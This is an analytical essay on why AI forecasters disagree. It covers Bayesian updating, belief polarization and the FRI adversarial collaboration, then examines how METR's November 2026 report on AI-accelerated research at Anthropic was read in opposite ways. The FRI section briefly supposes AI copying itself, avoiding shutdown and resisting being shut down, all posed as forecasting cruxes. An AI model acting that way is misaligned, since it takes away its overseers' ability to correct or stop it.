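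Evidence about the benchmark itself would do more to narrow the disagreement. If someone showed after the first pass that the benchmark tracks real work, the believer would move to 75% and the sceptic to 25%. If someone showed that it doesn't, they would return to 50% and 10%. Either finding would leave them closer together than the pass alone did, which is why comparisons between benchmark scores and actual work, such as Naam's, matter so much to both sides, even when the figures are rough.

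People can use an auxiliary assumption as an excuse if they adjust it after seeing the result. If a pass would raise the believer's estimate from 50% to 70%, the believer must accept a fall to 20% if the model fails. The sceptic's estimate would rise by 2 points after a pass and fall by about 2 after a failure. A sceptic who dismisses the benchmark when models pass it but cites it when they fail violates Bayes's rule, as does a believer who does the reverse.

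### When opposite conclusions are both reasonable

In this example both people become more confident of fast progress, but by different amounts. The same result can also reasonably make one person more confident and another less, as Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, although many psychologists have regarded this as plainly irrational.

They give the example of two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished game of chess between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger. Alice and Bob agree about the board and about what good chess looks like, and they reach different conclusions only because they have different background beliefs about who is playing which colour.

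A similar thing could happen with news about AI. Suppose a leading company delays its next model. If the company holds back its strongest models for testing, the chance of a delay might be 60% if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow. If it delays only disappointing models, the chances might be 20% and 50%. A believer who is 80% sure that the company holds back its strongest models should raise their probability of fast progress from 50% to about 60%. A sceptic who gives that explanation only a 20% chance should lower theirs from 10% to about 6%.

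Jern and his co-authors also work out when this can happen, assuming that both people agree on how the relevant factors are connected and differ only in their starting beliefs about them. If the factors they disagree about affect the evidence only through the hypothesis, both people must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions when another factor, such as who is playing white, also affects what they would expect to see. The same condition applies to convergence, so if it is ever rational for a believer to become less confident and a sceptic more confident after one result, it must sometimes be rational for each to become surer of what they already thought.

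Mixed evidence can also push people further apart. In one of their models, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. She also thinks that when the experts are wrong, their biases make studies no better than coin tosses. Bob holds the opposite views. After both read one study on each side, Alice should become about 88% sure that the death penalty deters crime, while Bob should fall from 20% to about 12%, because each has a reason to attribute the opposing study to bias.

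This shows that opposite movements can be rational, but not that they usually are. When Jern and colleagues filled in such models with random probabilities, only about 5% to 12% of the trials produced divergence, depending on the model and how they drew the numbers. They also describe their explanations of earlier experiments as only plausible. Benoît and Dubra (2019) go further in *When do populations polarize?*, arguing that we should often expect unbiased people to polarize in experiments of this kind.

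### Aumann's theorem and what it requires

Talking might seem able to resolve disagreements that come from different information or background beliefs. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a stronger result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have not exchanged their evidence.

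"Common knowledge" is a demanding condition. Each person has to know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Aumann notes that two people who trust each other can reach this state by telling each other their probabilities.

He illustrates this with a coin that could have any bias, each equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and now gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss, and the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each has made several tosses and neither knows how many the other made, one announcement may not be enough. But they can keep revising and announcing their figures, and the theorem implies that they will not stop until they agree.

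The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability is 70%, it must be 70% whatever information that person might have within that set, so the average over the whole set is also 70%. The same reasoning applies to the second person's probability. If the two people share a prior, both probabilities are averages for the same event over the same set, so they cannot differ.

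Forecasters of transformative AI publish their probabilities, read one another's reasons and still disagree, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. The most obvious candidate is the shared prior. Davidson's range shows that reasonable people can start from first-year chances that differ by a factor of ten. A prior in Aumann's sense also includes every auxiliary assumption, so to share one, the believer and sceptic above would have to begin with the same confidence in the benchmark.

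The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree "heartily". But he did not consider this conclusive, because people may respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic bias.

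That suspicion undermines the condition about trust. A sceptic who thinks company leaders are excited by their own products will not treat their forecast of 2028 as a sign that they have seen evidence others haven't. A believer may think that a sceptic's forecast reflects a dislike of hype. Each then learns less from the other's forecast than the theorem assumes. Even people who work together and presumably trust one another can continue to disagree, as the three forecasters who built the AI Futures Model did in August.

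Aumann's theorem makes it harder to explain a lasting disagreement by differences in what people happen to have read, though it can't be used to determine who is wrong. If two well-informed people have exchanged their reasons and still give probabilities of 10% and 60%, they should look for a difference in their priors or ask why they distrust each other's judgement.

### Drifting apart in a direction anyone could predict

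In all these models, nobody can expect their own opinion to move in a particular direction, a rule philosophers call Reflection. If you expect good evidence to make you more confident next year, you should already be more confident now. For example, before the benchmark result, the believer thinks there is a 60% chance of a pass, which would raise their probability of fast progress to 70%, and a 40% chance of a failure, which would lower it to 20%. The weighted average is 50%, where the believer started.

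The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that this rule makes the usual models a poor description of how people polarize, because people can often foresee which way they will drift. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school and had no view on a technical dispute. Most students at Oxford took one side and most at Harvard took the other, so Cohen could predict what he would come to think from his choice of university, although the choice was no evidence on the question. Someone choosing between a job at an AI company and one in an economics department could probably make a similar prediction about their timeline.

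Dorst suggests that people can move further apart because their evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it leaves them rationally unsure how confident they should be. The usual explanation is that they absorb their friends' opinions irrationally. His main example is a word puzzle. A fair coin toss determines whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word, and a player has a few seconds to find one. A player who finds a word knows exactly what to think, but one who finds nothing can't tell whether there is no word or they have missed something obvious.

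Suppose that players find half of the words that exist. In the standard model, a player who finds nothing should give a word a 1/3 chance. A quarter of players find a word and go to 100%, three-quarters go to 1/3, and the average is 50%, as Reflection requires. Dorst's version allows for subtle hints that a string is "word-like", which players respond to without being sure that they have seen them. When there is a word they have missed, they should go to 2/3, and when there is none, to 1/3:

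*¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 0.58*

The expected probability has risen from 50% to 58%. In every case, players also end up at least as close to the truth as in the standard model, so they have good reason to play. But over a long series of such puzzles, they will predictably become confident that more than half the strings have words.

Searching for flaws in an argument works much the same way, as Dorst explained to MIT News. Finding a flaw in a study gives you clear evidence against it, but if you find none, you may not know what to conclude. People tend to search harder for flaws in studies they disagree with, so over the years they find many clear faults in the other side's work and few in their own side's. A believer who examines every sceptical paper and a sceptic who examines every optimistic one could therefore move further apart, even if both were right about every flaw they found.

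Dorst's critics can accept his mathematics and still reject his conclusion. He proves that if updates are expected to improve accuracy, a person can rationally expect to drift only if evidence can be ambiguous in his sense. The philosopher Bernhard Salow had already argued in the other direction, that evidence cannot be ambiguous in this way because such drift would then be possible. Defenders of the standard model also say that a player who finds no word has learned just that, and should respond the same way whether or not there is one. If the player can't tell the two situations apart, it is hard to see why rationality should require a confidence of 2/3 in one and 1/3 in the other.

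Dorst replies that people who hear the missing word often feel they should have seen it, because they already knew the word. That seems true of word puzzles, but whether it is true of evidence about AI depends on how often people pick up real hints they cannot identify, which nobody has measured. His account is strongest as a warning that the number of errors someone finds in the other side's papers depends on how hard they looked as well as on the papers themselves.

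### Judging a study by its result

The less charitable explanation of polarization is biased assimilation, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the classic experiment in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each of these 48 students read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time, and the other compared them between neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result and the order in which students read the studies.

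Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 on a scale from −8 to +8, and that of the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. After reading both, supporters said on average that they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less favourable.

When students had read only a study's headline result, both groups reported that their views moved toward it. They diverged only after reading the details and criticisms, which gave them something to find fault with. This pattern fits Dorst's account and simple prejudice equally well.

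Later researchers have repeatedly confirmed that people rate evidence more highly when it supports their views, an effect that *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) calls well established. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found that people reading about gun control and affirmative action argued against the points they disliked and accepted the others uncritically. When they could choose what to read, they also sought out arguments for their own side.

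It is much less clear that mixed evidence makes people more extreme. The researchers in 1979 asked students how much they thought their opinions had changed, but did not compare those opinions before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and polarization when people reported how their own attitudes to capital punishment had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization happens but is infrequent. They suggest that some apparent polarization is people with no firm opinion forming a moderate one. However, Fryer, Jackson and Harms report that over half of their subjects polarized after reading the same research summaries.

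*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) is the best test of the original result. Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 procedure with 118 people and got the same pattern. Supporters said they had moved 2.6 points towards the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points away from it. But the original experiment had no control group, so Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned other people to read two studies in favour, two against, or some other combination. This let them measure how the evidence changed people's views without relying on people's own reports of the change.

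On that measure, neither group moved away from the evidence. According to the corrected figures in the paper's *Errata*, replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour would move supporters about 0.68 points towards the death penalty on a seven-point scale and opponents about 0.23 points, though the opponents' change was too small to distinguish from zero. Guess and Coppock also found no backlash in two other experiments. People seem to be poor judges of how evidence has changed their views, which is a reason to write forecasts down before reading a new report.

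A low rating for an unwelcome study can be reasonable rather than biased. Someone with good reasons to expect slow AI progress should suspect an error when a single study reports something astonishing, just as a doctor would repeat a test with an impossible result. But the suspicion should only limit how far they move towards the study's conclusion. A sceptic who doubts a study because its result is surprising, then cites the doubtful study as a further reason to expect slow progress, has counted the same opinion twice. None of these experiments concerned AI timelines, so they cannot show which side is more prone to this mistake.

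### Eight weeks of organised argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether well-informed opponents can persuade each other on a question about AI. In its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely and hardly changed each other's minds. Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged enough with each other's arguments. The institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened.

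Participants in the study forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not when transformative AI would arrive. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. The study's "sceptics" thought such a catastrophe very unlikely, but they could still expect transformative AI soon.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 "concerned" participants (AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group. The sceptics prepared by reading Karnofsky's series on the most important century and questioning specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side,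 during which the pair had to summarise each other's views.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Median year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
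| Median chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' median forecasts moved about five percentage points closer, almost entirely because six concerned participants lowered theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than because of anything the sceptics had said. At the end, the concerned group's median odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'.

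Participants and staff also proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. They turned 33 of the most promising into forecasting questions to be answered in ten minutes each, and studied four in more depth. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

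Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer to even that crux would narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This is the source of the often repeated finding that the study could close only about one point of a gap of roughly 20. The figure is an estimate of what will happen on average when the question is settled in 2030, not a change observed in 2023.

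Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. This follows from the Reflection rule, and it means a very confident person will find few strong cruxes. The institute also mentions that 2030 is a long way from 2100, and that participants may have missed the best questions.

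Different auxiliary assumptions also explain part of the divergence. If participants were asked to suppose that an AI had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might picture a machine defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture something harmless that met the wording of the question. They would then be forecasting different events, and both could confirm what they already thought.

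The institute doubts that misunderstanding was the main problem. In a survey at the end, each side stated the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Most participants were satisfied with their opponents, though one sceptic and three of the concerned group were not. A few thought the other side still misunderstood them, and summarising an argument does not prove that someone appreciates its strength.

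The institute's preferred explanation is that the groups had different expectations about the long run and, more fundamentally, different views of the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and doubted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with Ezra Karger, one of the study's leaders, also describes the sceptics as seeing the world as more resilient. Most of the disagreement disappeared when the question covered a wider range of harms over a thousand years.

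These explanations are plausible, but a study of 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed cannot show how much each explanation contributed. Rosenberg and his co-authors leave open whether motives other than finding the truth played a part. They also report that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its peers would change their minds. Following peers could be sensible if they would change their minds only in response to surprising news, or it could be conformity.

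The study is only indirect evidence about timelines. The two groups were two points apart on whether "powerful AI", defined as better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains, would exist by 2100. But people who agree about 2100 may still disagree about 2035. The 405-year gap over when AI would displace humans suggests that the groups had very different ideas of what would follow powerful AI. Participants found near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress to be weak cruxes for catastrophe. These should be much stronger cruxes for a dispute about arrival, because they bear on it directly and can be checked within a few years.

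### Nine months of news

LEAP gives some idea of how much people change their forecasts without an organised debate, on a question closer to transformative AI. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panelists where AI would stand by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale of technological impact. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one point of their first forecast. Of the rest, 15% moved up and 11% moved down.

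One point on this scale is a large difference. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. A panelist could go from one to the other and still count among the 74%, so that group may include people who changed their views substantially. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% in the first survey to 53% in the second. Among superforecasters, the most common choice rose from level 7 to level 8.

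| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Over nine months, the gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. The averages don't show why. The public may have seen less of the news about AI, or may have seen it and trusted it less. Only in the second case would the same evidence have left people further apart.

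## One report, opposite conclusions: METR on Anthropic's pace in November 2026

LEAP's averages show how far people changed their forecasts, but not how they reasoned. Several forecasters did explain in public how they had read METR's report of 5 November 2026, which investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the change.

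By the end of the month, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had called such revisions overdue. Karthik Tadepalli, a blogger who at first endorsed METR's findings, had written two posts arguing that people were reading too much into them.

### What METR saw, and what it could publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR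 did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, and METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic removed it on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. METR also warned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it showed overall.

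### How METR arrived at a factor of two

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
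| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, though neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 makes it harder to apply the result to AI in general. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make them a misleading comparison.

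Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe, but a smaller change of pace is still possible. A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data quite well.

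### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training runs faster than usual.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for the 80%. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and has not seen the full version. Outsiders can't check the most important judgement in the report, so they have had to use other evidence to judge whether it is plausible.

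In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees chose emojis to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. By October 2026 the reported speedup had reached 12 times. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used to argue that its models could not yet automate research. It objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". Since that survey supported a reassuring conclusion and the Slack polls support an alarming one, it is hard to accuse METR of doubting only the results it dislikes.

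### The AI Futures Project brings its dates forward

Lifland and colleagues published their revision on 10 November. They combined METR's two numbers into one, a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The arithmetic is roughly:

*2^0.8 = 1.74*

Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. The speed-up was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the fast scenario the group is best known for. They then tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

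| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up gained from each extra index point | July or December 2027 |
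| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can keep accelerating progress | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

Most of these six results depend on Anthropic's index, its staff's impressions or METR's estimate, so their apparent broad agreement does not come from six independent findings. If Anthropic's acceleration were smaller than METR thinks, several of the dates would shift later together.

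The last method has another weakness: by keeping only the simulations that match 1.7, it treats METR's estimate as an observed fact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3. Suppose METR was seven times more likely to report a figure this high if the speed-up was real than if it wasn't. A forecaster who began at 4% should then end at about 23%. To go much higher, that forecaster would have to decide that the 4% was a mistake. Lifland and colleagues think their model was wrong somewhere, but they could not establish where and call their analysis of the question highly preliminary.

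They make an even bolder forecast for TED-AI, which would also beat top experts outside AI research, giving it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 were 70%, for example, they would have to believe that TED-AI had a 50% to 93% chance of following it by the end of that year.

### From AI research to everything else

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first disputes that second step. He points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect slow progress already accept that AI research may be automated soon. But they doubt that the resulting systems could quickly master law, medicine or management, because someone would first have to collect data from those fields, which takes time even if AI does the research.

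Suppose METR's report raises two people's estimates of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 10% to 50%, but they differ on this auxiliary assumption. One thinks that if such a researcher arrives, there is an 80% chance of TED-AI by the end of the year, so their forecast for TED-AI should rise from 8% to 40%. The other puts that chance at 10%, so their forecast should rise from 1% to 5%.

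Tadepalli is right that METR's evidence doesn't help to choose between 80% and 10%. A believer can reply that thousands of tireless researchers would work on this problem and might find ways to learn from much less data. That is possible, but it is a prediction that METR did not test. Tadepalli finds the obstacle plausible but doesn't claim to have studied it closely.

Ramez Naam had earlier compared benchmarks with work inside AI companies and argued that progress on well-specified tasks, the kind METR's doubling covers, was pulling further ahead of progress on real work. He had also questioned the index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, reports that he rescaled the model's score in the spring. It suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch's, which would inflate its own scores. METR suggests the opposite, that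 Anthropic tunes its models less than its competitors do, and the published data can't settle which is right.

Naam's objection is stronger against TED-AI than against a superhuman AI researcher. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments that a program can score, which is close to what the index measures. But choosing good experiments isn't a well-specified task, and Naam's figures came from the AI companies' own staff.

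### How fast would the researchers have to be working?

Cotra worked out what METR's estimate implied about people's daily work. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software. If software had supplied half of past progress and training runs kept growing as usual, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

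Software progress also depends on computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so sustaining the faster pace takes more help every month. Cotra estimates that each researcher is sped up about ten times, though she calls this figure very uncertain. She compares it to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She was struck by how close her estimate was to the 12 times in the Slack polls.

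For Tadepalli, figures like these are a reason to doubt the premise. In his first, favourable article he had used a speed-up of seven times, which was enough to explain most of METR's result. He later worked out what it would mean, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45*

Multiplying labour by seven raises progress 2.9-fold, and cutting computing power for experiments by 91% would cancel that gain. If the speed-up were real, Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of that computing power to losing its AI models. By a similar calculation, it should also prefer dismissing 98% of its researchers to losing the models. Tadepalli suspects that few of those researchers would agree.

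When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

The question is better than the Slack poll's because it makes people think about what they would give up. Tadepalli also suspects that someone who reports being 12 times as productive would hesitate to say 1,100% more productive. But the answers aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's researchers compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, while an estimate of AI's total effect has to compare them with no AI. The two companies may also differ. Tadepalli accepts that the true speed-up was slightly greater than the survey suggests.

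Greenblatt had doubted a smaller figure in the spring, when Anthropic reported that Mythos made its staff four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he took this to mean that the company would find its AI as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought that very unlikely, but said he would radically shorten his timeline if he came to believe it. Greenblatt and Cotra therefore agree about what a large speed-up would mean, but whether one has happened remains an open question.

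The amount of code Anthropic produces has become a very poor measure of its progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), but nobody thinks that its researchers became five times more productive between spring and summer.

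### More experiments, or an old improvement arriving late

Someone who accepts that Anthropic sped up can still attribute this to something other than AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli noticed that it had not done so for the computing power used for experiments. He calculates that if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times faster with no help from AI.

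Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic would have been foolish not to increase its computing power, because researchers who can suddenly test more ideas need more computers to test them on. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he assumes that the company's computing power grew in proportion to its researchers' capacity to test ideas. Greenblatt's formula then attributes 55% of the combined effect to AI and 45% to the extra computing power. If the two together account for METR's 80%, AI's own share of the acceleration is 44%.

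| Overall speed-up | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

At METR's central estimate, Tadepalli's correction reduces the speed-up due to AI from 1.7 to 1.4. That is a large change for forecasters who filter their simulations by this number.

Tadepalli's argument depends on what Anthropic should have done, though, and he has no data on what it did. Chips are expensive, and a company loses revenue when it takes them from paying customers. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals combine experiments with training and serving customers, so they neither confirm nor refute Tadepalli's account.

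How much of the gain to credit to AI is also debatable. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made them worth running, AI was a cause of the whole gain. But a forecaster needs to know whether the gain can continue, and a company can't get more chips as easily as it can run more copies of a model.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* a few weeks after METR's report. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI agents doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by a similar factor, also in a single step. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have been later to get the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement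 learning for reasoning.

This explanation has considerable strengths. Its proposed cause has already had an effect of the right size, and Epoch AI had found in April that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. It also helps explain the awkward 1.4. If OpenAI's speed-up was already part of the industry's trend before October 2025, including every developer would make Anthropic's later speed-up look smaller.

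METR could accept much of this, since it too thought that other factors had contributed to the change in late 2025. But its 80% figure refers to the pace in October 2026. Cotra's argument that ideas get harder to find suggests that something had to sustain the faster pace. However, OpenAI's scores also kept rising at their faster rate after 2024 without much help from AI agents, so a lasting speed-up is not in itself a sign that AI caused it. METR may have had better reasons for its 80% figure, but if so, they are in the part that Anthropic removed.

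### Google DeepMind's recovery

Tadepalli's remaining evidence is that Google DeepMind caught up with its competitors. If AI models were now the main force behind AI research, the companies with the best internal models should have been pulling away from the rest. In the spring, Google DeepMind seemed well behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and Tadepalli himself had written it off. By November its new Gemini models were doing very well on benchmarks. He could not see how this had happened if better internal AI was what mattered most.

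Google DeepMind's account supported him at first. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one Gemini 4 model to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

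On 29 November, a week after Tadepalli's first post, The News International published *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. If he is right, the recovery may be an example of AI speeding up research rather than a counterexample.

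The October statement deserves more weight, because it came with measurements and an executive has an incentive to present his lab as leading. The two statements can also be partly reconciled if AI sped up some releases without changing the overall rate of progress. Either way, Tadepalli's inference was not very strong, because a lab can catch up by spending more or by copying what worked elsewhere. As he acknowledges, the gap between the companies' internal models may also be wider than the gap between their public ones.

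### Whether to trust the source

Anthropic's public wording made its acceleration sound smaller than its private analysis did, even though the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and might have had an interest in appearing to accelerate. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August the company said publicly AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

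The factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already passed it, while the company's share filing said only that it "may imminently" do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic therefore has reasons to exaggerate the acceleration to investors and to play it down to regulators and critics.

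METR has its own incentive to report rapid acceleration, since such news makes its work seem more important. But it published the low estimates beside the high ones and disclosed how much was missing. Brinsa notes that the main conclusion was the judgement of most of the staff who worked on the assessment, which implies it was not unanimous.

The redactions should make readers more cautious about either conclusion. Those who trust METR's judgement can treat the hidden evidence as support for METR's conclusion, because METR reached it after seeing that evidence, but they can't check whether the evidence also fits Tadepalli's explanation or nostalgebraist's. Readers who put little trust in METR have only one index and a confidence interval to go on.

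### Was it news?

Mowshowitz barely changed his mind, because he had expected something like this. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, but six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with its Opus 5.5 model. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that many of the people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier, and asks what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic.

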